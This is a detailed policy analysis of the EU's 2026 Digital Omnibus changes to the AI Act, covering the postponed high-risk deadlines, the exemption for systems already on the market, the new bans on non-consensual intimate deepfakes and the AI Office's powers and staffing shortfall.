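Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would have issued a formal decision once enough support was available, such as harmonised standards, common specifications and guidelines. The duties would have started six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for AI in products. If the Commission made no decision, they would have started on backstop dates, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. Those backstop dates are now law.

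If the Commission had confirmed on 2 February 2027 that the support was ready, the software firm would have had to comply from 2 August 2027, four months earlier than under the final law. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the firm's deadline, because the backstop would have come first.

Parliament and the Council dropped the conditional start. Recital 40 of the Omnibus cites legal certainty and avoiding further delays as reasons to have the support ready on time. Parliament had wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan, and six months is short notice for a firm that may have to collect new data and retrain its system. The conditional design would also have given the Commission a lot of discretion. If seven of the nine main standards were ready, the Commission could have decided that was enough or waited for the other two, and companies and campaigners would have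 lobbied it either way.

In its proposal, the Commission justified the lack of an impact assessment by saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But there was at least one option to compare, because Parliament chose fixed dates over the conditional start four months later.

Dropping the conditional start probably did the public little harm. If the Commission had waited for the human oversight standard, which may not be ready until around June 2027, the Annex III duties would have started around the backstop date anyway. They could have started earlier only if the Commission had accepted guidelines or an incomplete set of standards as sufficient.

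The choice has more effect on the incentive to finish the standards. Under the conditional design, finishing the standards early would have brought the duties forward, so companies whose experts help to write them could have gained time by working slowly, though only until the backstop date in June 2027. A company that had already prepared might have pushed for an early finish, since its unready competitors would have suffered most. Under fixed dates, working slowly doesn't delay the duties. If the oversight standard is late, the software firm must comply with Article 14 without it.

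But this works only if companies believe the new dates will hold. The original date, 2 August 2026, was also fixed, and legislators moved it, partly because the standards were late. A company that expects them to do so again has as much reason to work slowly as under the Commission's design, and there is no backstop to limit the delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension because the Omnibus does not link the duties to the publication of standards, but the original Act did not link them either.

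The Omnibus also sets deadlines for the Commission, which must publish guidelines for AI in products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after their sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Recital 40 says that the Commission should have other support ready "in due time", but a recital explains a law and does not itself create a duty.

### Two identical hiring tools

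The 2024 Act already exempted existing high-risk systems until their design changed significantly (Article 111(2)). The original recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the exemption by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for existing users. This makes sense for a bank that has relied on the same credit-scoring system for years. But when legislators postponed the application date, they also postponed the exemption's cut-off, so the exemption now covers systems launched after the Omnibus became law but before the new cut-off.

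Suppose two firms develop identical software for ranking job applicants. Neither product keeps logs or shows recruiters why an applicant scored badly. One firm launches in June 2027 and the other in January 2028.

Under the original timetable, both firms would have had to comply from launch, because both dates fall after 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The June firm can therefore launch without logs, explanations or the other high-risk safeguards, and its software stays exempt after the duties start because it is already on the market. The January firm has to add the safeguards, write the documentation and assess its software's conformity before selling it.

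The 16-month delay therefore has no fixed end for the June software, which stays exempt until the firm significantly changes its design. If the firm does that in 2030, the software must meet all the high-risk requirements from then on. The exemption also covers employers that use the software, because the article applies to "operators", which includes deployers. An employer that buys the June software in 2029 does not have to appoint a competent overseer or tell applicants that it uses the software. Only the Act's prohibitions apply regardless of when a system reached the market.

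Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports similar criticism from Laura Caroli, who helped to negotiate the Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP. Caroli also used hiring software as her example and said that it could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Lagodinsky called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it encourages companies to launch systems before the duties start, especially the riskiest ones, because those have the most obligations.

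Legal 500 gives the best reason to think the problem may be smaller than this. A company that launches early loses the exemption with its next significant design change, and software rarely stays the same for long. The original recital says a significant change means the same in substance as a "substantial modification", a term used elsewhere in the Act. Replacing the model that scores the applicants would presumably count as one, unlike moving a button. Retraining the same model on newer applications is harder to classify. In November 2025, the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. If it reads the term broadly, the June software could lose its exemption within a year or two, while a narrow reading could protect it for much longer.

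The exemption also gives the June firm a reason not to improve its product. Suppose it finds that the software underrates applicants with career breaks and that only a major redesign would fix this. The redesign would bring the software under all the high-risk rules at once, so the firm may prefer a small patch that only partly works.

The duties for AI in products moved by 12 months, but the cut-off for the exemption moved by 24. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system, although the duties for AI in products began a year later. A new AI-based medical device launched in January 2027 would have missed the exemption and had to comply from August 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the cut-off is now the date each category's duties begin, which for such devices is 2 August 2028.

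The Commission argued that its proposal should not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither the range of systems covered nor the requirements for them. The same kinds of system still count as high-risk, but the June software would have had to comply under the old cut-off and does not under the new one. The argument therefore fails for every system launched between the two dates.

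The legislators could have given existing hiring software a deadline instead of an open-ended exemption, as they did for some other AI products. Providers of older image generators must start marking their output by 2 December 2026, and providers of general-purpose models launched before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. A similar deadline for hiring software would have kept the extra time for companies without exempting anyone permanently, although some firms would have had to pay to change products they had sold lawfully.

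### One early sale covers later copies

According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption applies to each type and model of system, not to each copy. It depends on when a provider lawfully placed the first unit on the EU market or put it into service. If the June firm sells one licence before 2 December 2027 and 5,000 afterwards, all 5,001 are exempt as long as the design stays unchanged. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note on the Commission's proposal, calls the exemption a "significant divergence" from how companies must comply for hardware products.

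Under the rule, regulators do not have to treat two copies of the same program differently because one was sold a week later. The rule also gives a firm whose software is nearly finished in November 2027 a strong reason to sell it to one customer before the end of the month. Article 111(2) does not mention types and models, so the Court of Justice could still interpret the exemption more narrowly than the recital does.

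The Omnibus contains no estimate of how many systems the later cut-off exempts, and the law firms that have summarised it give none either. Soares quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, who expects that "a large part" of the high-risk systems marketed before December 2027 will never have to comply. Vranken gives no figure, and he includes systems marketed before August 2026, which the original law already exempted. Measuring the effect of the Omnibus would require counting the types of Annex III system first marketed in the 16 months after August 2026, and the products first marketed in the 24 months after that same date. The EU's database of high-risk systems will not provide the number, because exempt systems do not have to appear in it.

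### The deadline for public authorities

The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities. The original recital describes this end date as exceptional and refers to public accountability. People cannot switch welfare offices the way they can sometimes switch employers or banks.

The 2030 date was already in the original Act, although Cooley's summary of the final law lists it as an extension from August 2026. The Omnibus makes the date apply to more systems by moving the cut-off for existing systems later. Suppose a firm launches a system for assessing benefit claims in June 2027. Under the old cut-off, the system would have had to comply from the start. Now it counts as an existing system, so the firm and the welfare office have until August 2030, more than three years after the launch. A similar system launched in January 2028 must comply immediately.

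The rule covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities". If the June firm markets its hiring software only to private companies but a city council buys it, the firm could argue that the 2030 deadline does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the council's job applicants would have no more protection than those at a private company.

### What other laws cover in the meantime

If the CV-sorting software rejects an applicant in March 2027, she can still rely on data protection and employment law. Article 2(7) of the amended Act preserves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under the GDPR, she can ask the employer for a copy of her data. If software alone made a decision that significantly affects her, she can usually ask for a person to review it. The organisation responsible for processing data must also assess the risks beforehand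 if the processing is likely to be especially risky for people. Article 27(4) of the AI Act lets deployers reuse relevant parts of that assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment.

Employment law prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because of their sex or ethnic origin, whether a person or a program sorts the applications. In some countries, employers must also consult staff representatives before they introduce certain kinds of software, but this protects existing employees more than applicants.

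These laws have gaps that the postponed duties were meant to fill. If a recruiter looks at the ranking and makes the final decision, the employer can argue that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. The applicant may not know about the software, because the AI Act's duty to tell her has not started. If she suspects discrimination, the logs and bias tests that could help her prove it may not exist. An equality body can request, through the market surveillance authority, documents kept under the AI Act, but the software firm does not have to produce most of them yet.

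The gap is different for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which must already meet EU safety laws. Recital 37 of the Omnibus lists the risks that the AI Act covers in addition to these laws, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A scanner might pass all the existing safety tests and still miss tumours more often in women than in men.

The gap in protection depends on the product, because some safety laws may already contain rules as strict as the AI Act's. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify where they do. Lagodinsky argued that existing product laws lack safeguards specific to AI. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful, and said that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law included rules on AI. Both were criticising proposals to move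 products out of the AI Act altogether, but the lack of AI-specific rules also matters while the Act's rules for products are on hold.

The parts of the AI Act that already apply, such as the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the duties of model providers, help job applicants only a little, because none requires the employer to have someone who can understand and overrule a ranking.

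## What else the 2026 amendment loosened and tightened

Unlike the postponement, the Omnibus's other changes to the AI Act have no end date. Some come from the Commission's proposal of November 2025, reproduced in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), an Estonian government file. Parliament and the Council softened several of the Commission's cuts but also added others of their own. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes made to the text after May 2026 as mainly technical, so the two institutions had settled the substance by then.

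### Machinery and other products

Under the original timetable, a factory robot whose AI keeps it from hitting workers would have come under the high-risk duties in August 2027. The Omnibus moves the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers such robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, follow their own sector's laws, and very little of the AI Act applies to them directly. The Commission had not proposed this change, but the final text included it after disagreement about Annex I had held up the EU negotiators' deal.

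To replace the lost duties, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other products start.

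If the Commission does this well and on time, the robot's maker will have to provide much the same safeguards under a different law. But the list leaves out Article 26, so the Commission does not have to carry over the factory owner's duty to put a trained person with real authority in charge of the robot. If the Commission is late, as it was with its guidelines on high-risk systems, there is no fallback, and the maker would only have to meet the existing machinery rules. The change gives manufacturers a single rulebook, at the risk of less operator oversight for factory workers.

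Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 where their makers can skip some of the Act's duties. It may do this only if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. Article 14, on human oversight, is among the duties it may limit. The European Union's side-by-side table of 8 May 2026 shows that the recital explaining this power is in the draft agreement but in none of the three institutions' opening texts. If the Commission applies the conditions strictly, manufacturers avoid duplicate paperwork and nobody loses protection. But it is difficult to decide what counts as equivalent, because a device law might require that a doctor can switch a scanner off but not that anyone warns her about automation bias.

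The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which the Commission had left unchanged. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety do not qualify. In a lift, for example, an AI system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but one that decides which lift goes to which floor does not. Any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever purpose the provider gives it. The change gives providers more certainty, but passengers could lose both operator and public oversight if a provider misjudges what happens when its system fails.

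### Training, registration and smaller firms

Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies that develop or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with encouragement from governments. Under the final text, companies must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that sends its recruiter a short online course has probably complied, even if she finishes it without understanding what an AI system's score means.

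The legislators' reason was that a strict literacy duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. That is fair for a bakery that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot. It is less convincing for an employer that uses AI to sort job applicants, because the separate training rule for high-risk systems does not start until December 2027. The old literacy duty was already in force, so employees and the people they assess lost an existing protection, mainly through weaker operator oversight.

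The Commission's registration proposal would have reduced public oversight much more than the final law does. Some systems in Annex III areas are exempt from the high-risk duties because they only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a uniform layout. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, and the 2024 Act requires them to enter any system they consider exempt in the EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish these entries. Parliament and the Council kept them but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available, so a journalist can still see that a firm has claimed an exemption but not why. The change saves firms little, since they must still write down their full assessment, which authorities can demand.

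The Omnibus also extends relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the rules for high-risk providers, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. The Commission wanted the same relief for prohibited practices, which would have cut this firm's maximum from €35 million to €7 million, but the legislators refused.

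Lawmakers let small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of their quality management, which only the very smallest could do before. Unlike the Commission, they excluded firms with partner or linked companies. Growing companies benefit from these changes, but public oversight becomes somewhat less of a deterrent. A company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a firm with 300 employees can rank a million applicants.

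Some less prominent changes also affect public oversight:

- The Commission gave up, at its own request, the power to make the code of practice for model providers generally valid, which could have extended the code's reach to companies that had refused to sign.
- Equality bodies now request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them go directly to the company. The authority must respond without undue delay, a condition missing from the proposal, but this is little help in a country that has not appointed one.
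- Companies may test more kinds of high-risk products in real conditions outside a sandbox. For cars, aircraft and other Section B products, the Commission proposed voluntary agreements with few fixed conditions. The final law lets member states decide, but they must apply most of the Act's safeguards for such tests.
- A company whose AI system someone else turns into a high-risk one must share documentation, known failures and technical access with the new provider, unless it has ruled out such a use. The legislators spelled out this duty and added fines for breaking it. The new provider gains information it needs to build in oversight.

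### The new bans

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs behind them, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

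Nobody may sell an app designed to undress people in photos. An ordinary photo editor is harder to judge, because its maker does not intend such use. The European Union's final text sets out a test for these tools:

1. Can users produce the prohibited material repeatedly, without significant technical changes to the system, and could the provider have foreseen this? If only an expert who retrains the model can do it, the provider has not broken the ban.
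2. If users can, does the provider have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it? These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks.
3. Does the provider correct misuse that it notices or that people report?

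A photo editor fails the test if anyone can make a fake nude image of a colleague by typing a sentence, with no filter to block it. It also fails if the provider learns of a wording that gets past the filter and does nothing. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. A provider can quickly change the filter on an editor it runs on its own website, but it cannot recall copies of an open-source model.

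Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home is not covered and would have to be dealt with under other laws.

The ban on intimate images also probably doesn't cover every image in the scandal that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, mentions a fake image Grok made of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The recitals exclude partly nude images that don't show intimate parts, so the AI Act would probably still allow that picture.

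Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports two further criticisms. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, argues that requiring victims to be identifiable sets too high a bar. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants whoever makes or shares an image to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. Under the recitals, providers of tools intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, which partly meets Semenzin's point.

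Signs of enforcement were mixed on the ban's first day. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. But nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not named their AI Act regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day is too short to judge a ban, though websites run from outside the EU will remain hard for regulators to reach.

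The bans strengthen public oversight, because authorities can now order these tools off the market and impose the Act's highest fines. They don't strengthen operator oversight. Women and girls, the main targets of such images, benefit most. Sellers of undressing apps can no longer sell them legally, and providers of general image tools have to pay for safeguards.

### The AI Office's wider remit

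Besides general-purpose models, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of the providers of two groups of AI systems.

The first group consists of systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. Another firm that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority, as would an employer using either tool. The Commission's proposal did not mention corporate groups, so a developer might have avoided the office's supervision by putting its model and its app in separate subsidiaries. The legislators closed this gap and added exceptions for critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The proposal already excluded AI in Annex I products.

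The second group consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA. The Commission already supervises these platforms, so one institution can look at both the platform and its AI.

The Commission wanted to define the AI Office's powers later, in its own implementing act. Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law instead. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, demand access to an AI system and order the company to keep data. If a company defies a binding order for information, the office can impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can also close a case by making a company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them. It must publish such decisions and its findings of non-compliance.

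This is a clear gain for public oversight if the AI Office has the staff to use its powers. Large developers also benefit, since they deal with one supervisor instead of up to 27. But national authorities can no longer act alone against these providers. An authority that suspects a breach can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If it declines, no other authority can take over the case under the AI Act. Under the recitals, the Commission may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees.

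### Sensitive data for detecting bias

If an employer's software shortlists 20 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 12 percent from another, nobody can detect the gap without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

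The change could strengthen operator oversight by letting employers check for bias that comes from how they use a system. A privacy advocate could object that many more organisations may now hold data on people's health, religion or ethnicity, and that each decides for itself, at least at first, whether it needs that data. Job applicants who might benefit from these checks also risk having their data leaked.

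The final law is stricter than the Commission's proposal, which would have allowed processing where it was "necessary", even for high-risk systems. The legislators restored the requirement of strict necessity. Organisations must first consider whether synthetic, anonymised or other data would do. They must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects applicants, but it may prevent an authority from repeating the test later. The permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so a careless employer can choose not to.

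### Why the changes do not add up to a score

The table compares the main changes with the 2024 Act. All of them are permanent unless legislators amend the law again.

| Change | Commission's proposal | Final law | Effect on oversight | Who gains, who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | No change | Separate AI rules by August 2028 | Operator: probably weaker | Manufacturers; factory workers |
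| Overlapping product duties | No such power | Commission may limit duties if protection is equivalent | Both: depends on its decisions | Manufacturers; product users |
| Safety component | No change | Narrower definition, but dangerous failures still count | Both: slightly weaker | Manufacturers; product users |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage training | Companies support training, with no guaranteed level | Operator: weaker | Companies; staff and people they assess |
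| Registration of exempt systems | Abolish | Keep, with two items fewer | Public: slightly weaker | Providers; journalists and researchers |
| Small mid-caps | Simpler paperwork and lower fines | Same, except for fines on prohibited practices | Public: weaker | Growing firms; people their systems affect |
| Intimate images and child abuse material | No ban | Two bans from December 2026 | Public: stronger | Potential victims; sellers of such tools |
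| AI Office's remit | Wider, with powers defined later | Wider, with powers in the law | Public: stronger but centralised | AI Office; national authorities |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Wider, with a looser test | Wider, if strictly necessary | Operator: disputed | People facing bias; people whose data leak |

Counting the rows on each side would not show whether the Omnibus weakened oversight overall, because the totals depend on how one divides the changes. Orrick counts eight changes, including the postponement, and the two bans could be one row or two. The rows also differ in importance, since deleting two database items matters far less than moving a whole class of products to another law.

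Even a careful weighting would have to trade one group's protection against another's. A woman is better protected when an app can no longer undress her in a photo, but that does not give a factory worker a trained colleague who can stop a robot. Some of the values are also still unknown. The change in the machinery row could be just a move to a different rulebook or a serious loss of protection, depending on requirements the Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

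## Staff and money at the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise and wrote stronger powers into the law. But the office needs staff to read the documents and test the models, and it was short of people even before it received the extra work.

### How many people work there

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. After revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told him in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The total was 145 at the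 end of July, days before the office's enforcement powers began, according to a Commission official cited by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

| Date | Whole office | Safety unit | Regulation and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | |
| End of 2025 (planned) | About 160 | | |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | |
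| July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 |

The AI Office missed its target of adding 35 people by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it had grown by fewer than 20. These are net figures, and the office also had to replace people who left. At least two moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer.

The total also overstates how many people supervise AI developers. In July, the safety unit and the regulation and compliance team together had 72 members, half the staff. The rest worked in four other teams.

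Reports give different numbers for the enforcement staff, probably because they count different teams. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter calling for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. That is close to both the 34 people in regulation and compliance and the 38 in the safety unit, so anyone who quotes 35 or 36 is probably counting one team and leaving out the other, which halves the total. The difference between Virkkunen's "over 40" in the safety unit in June and the official's 38 in July is harder to explain, but too small to matter much. A few people may have left, or she may have included temporary staff whom the official did not count.

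### The 38 extra posts

Soares also reported that the Commission had proposed 38 additional employees for the office's new enforcement tasks. The safety unit is the same size, so the two figures are easy to confuse, but a more common error is to assume that the 38 new people are already being hired. The new posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, for example, reported that Brussels was recruiting additional staff, but the Commission may have been filling vacancies at the time.

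The proposal may also have been smaller than the office's original plan. In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. It is unclear whether the 38 posts are a reduced version of that plan, part of it or a separate request.

The budget negotiations suggest that the Commission got most of the staff it asked for, but they do not prove that the AI Office did. In September 2026, the Council proposed cutting about €1 billion from the draft budget. It still accepted the Commission's staffing plans unchanged, according to its *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). Parliament's budget committee then voted to reverse all the Council's cuts, according to *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026),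 a summary by Parliament's research service (EPRS).

Negotiators reached a deal on 11 November. They restored some of the administrative money the Council had wanted to cut, including €12.3 million for managing the EU's research programme, according to the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026). EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) highlights increases for programmes such as research, humanitarian aid and student exchanges. Parliament adopted the budget on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*.

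There are two reasons not to count the 38 posts as granted. First, the Council accepted the staffing plans of the EU institutions in general, without naming the AI Office, and it wanted "stable staffing levels". If the Commission's total stays the same, the office can gain 38 people only if other departments lose as many. Second, the staffing plans do not cover external personnel, such as people on fixed-term contracts, whom the Commission counts separately in its *Working documents 2027* (2026). Some of the 38 could be external personnel.

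Even if the office has the posts, filling them takes several months. Most people hired under the 2027 budget will therefore probably start well over a year after the code of practice was adopted and many months after the office gained its enforcement powers.

### How many people it would need

Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who complained about the code of practice, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. They had 72 in July 2026 and would have 110 if all 38 extra people joined them.

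Christoph cites a lower figure from Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To grow from 72 to 160 by then, the two units would have to add at least 20 people a year. The whole office gained about that many between autumn 2025 and July 2026, so it would have to assign nearly all its new staff to supervision or hire faster.

Both figures are judgements, because no regulator has long experience of how many hours it takes to check a developer's risk assessment. But both are more than twice the present staff, so a shortage is likely even if each is somewhat too high. Voss also gave his number before the Omnibus widened the office's remit, so by his own reasoning he might now ask for more.

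The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act also investigates large technology companies. Christoph notes that this team had more staff and more experience than the AI Office, including years of enforcing competition law. It opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect for the largest platforms.

### The comparison with the UK

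The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. The AI Office had roughly half as many staff in total at about that time. Transformer also cites figures from the Center for Future Generations showing that the institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. These sums are starting funds rather than annual budgets, so they are a poor guide to what either body can spend now.

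The comparison is imperfect because the institute does not enforce a law. Its staff can spend all their time on advanced models, while the AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities. Enforcement also takes lawyers to establish the facts, hear the company's side and prepare for a possible court case. This suggests the AI Office needs more people than a research institute. But it can order a company to hand over documents that the institute can only request, which should save some effort.

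The UK's staff of 250 is therefore not a target for the EU, but it shows that a European government could recruit a large team in this field within about two years of setting it up.

### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found recent job advertisements from the office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. The British institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

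Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, says the hiring procedure takes several months and some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives donations from the institute, but Uuk's account is consistent with the office's missed target.

The Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI specialists. There is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities as well, though Baneth thinks this is more likely an unspoken political wish than a formal rule. The British institute advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

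Few of the remaining specialists want to move to Brussels. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said the pool of European AI talent is very small and the most sought-after people often go to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

The shortage extends beyond the AI Office. In its budget proposal for 2028 to 2034, the Commission acknowledges that it lacks specialists in IT security and AI, and says that an earlier 5 percent staff cut limited its ability to respond to urgent needs. heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU* reports that the Commission wants 2,500 more such specialists across EU authorities. The new budget will start too late to help the office through its first year of enforcement.

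These obstacles make each other worse. Suppose an engineer in Amsterdam applies to the AI Office in January and would accept half her market salary to work in the public interest. In March, a company offers her a job and wants an answer within a week. If the Commission doesn't decide until June, it loses one of the few candidates willing to accept its pay. Some such people have joined. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the British institute.

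The slow hiring procedure is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, since the pay scales and the citizenship requirement apply far beyond the AI Office. It is unclear how much a faster procedure would help, because the British institute differs from the AI Office in pay, nationality rules and bureaucracy, and its success does not show which difference matters most.

Slow hiring also left senior posts empty. In autumn 2025, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, the person responsible for evaluating general-purpose models. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The duties for model providers began in August 2025, so the office began supervising them without the two people meant to lead its technical work. The vacancies did less immediate harm because the office could not yet use the Act's investigative powers or impose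 fines, but the year before those powers took effect was also its chance to develop tests and train staff.

### Help from outside

The office can also draw on people it does not employ. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who can formally alert the office to a systemic risk. The office can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model. With technical access to the model, including its source code, these evaluators may be able to check claims that officials could otherwise only read. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

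The panel's sixty experts are not full-time staff, so their number is not directly comparable to the 72 people in the two main units. If each expert could spare two working days a month, together they would do about as much work as six full-time employees. They also create work for the office, because an official has to read each alert and decide how to respond.

Christoph considers the pool of outside evaluators qualified to assess the most capable models even smaller than the office's own team. The UK institute and the developers want to hire the same specialists, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Outside experts can add skills that the office lacks, but officials still have to decide whether a company has broken the law and defend that decision in court.

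### Whether a shortage can weaken an unchanged law

The Omnibus did not reduce the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the AI Office has more staff than it did in 2025. Public oversight can still weaken if the office's work grows faster than its staff.

Suppose a thorough evaluation of one model takes six people four months, and half of the safety unit's 38 members are free to do this work. They could complete nine evaluations a year. If developers release 18 models with systemic risk in a year, the office can test half of them. If they later release 36, it can test only a quarter even though nobody has changed the law or cut a post, which is drift in Hacker's sense.

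The EU has had a similar problem with its data protection law, the GDPR. Every member state applies the same text, but critics have accused some national authorities of lacking resources and applying it inconsistently, according to Christoph. The AI Office avoids this inconsistency because it alone supervises model providers, but no other authority can step in under the AI Act if the Office is overstretched.

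The AI Office can partly make up for its small size by choosing its cases well. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and suggests cyber risks as a possible starting point. Large fines also help, because a company may comply even if it thinks an investigation is unlikely. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on AI models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

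But concentrating on the largest developers leaves less time for everyone else. The office might never contact a smaller company that publishes a misleading summary of its training data. Providers of the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the office's supervision could also go unchecked, since national authorities can no longer act alone against them.

There is little sign that anyone kept the office small to weaken the AI Act. The citizenship requirement covers the whole Commission, and the Council wanted stable staffing across the EU institutions. The shortage is closer to dismantling by default, because Parliament and the Council gave the office new tasks in one law and left its staffing to a separate budget. MEPs could support both without voting on whether the office had enough staff for the work.

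A staff shortage that lasts a year while new people arrive would be an ordinary delay. The shortage would be harder to excuse if the office still had about 145 people in December 2027, three years after Voss asked for 200 in two of its units alone.

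## The first months of enforcement against model developers

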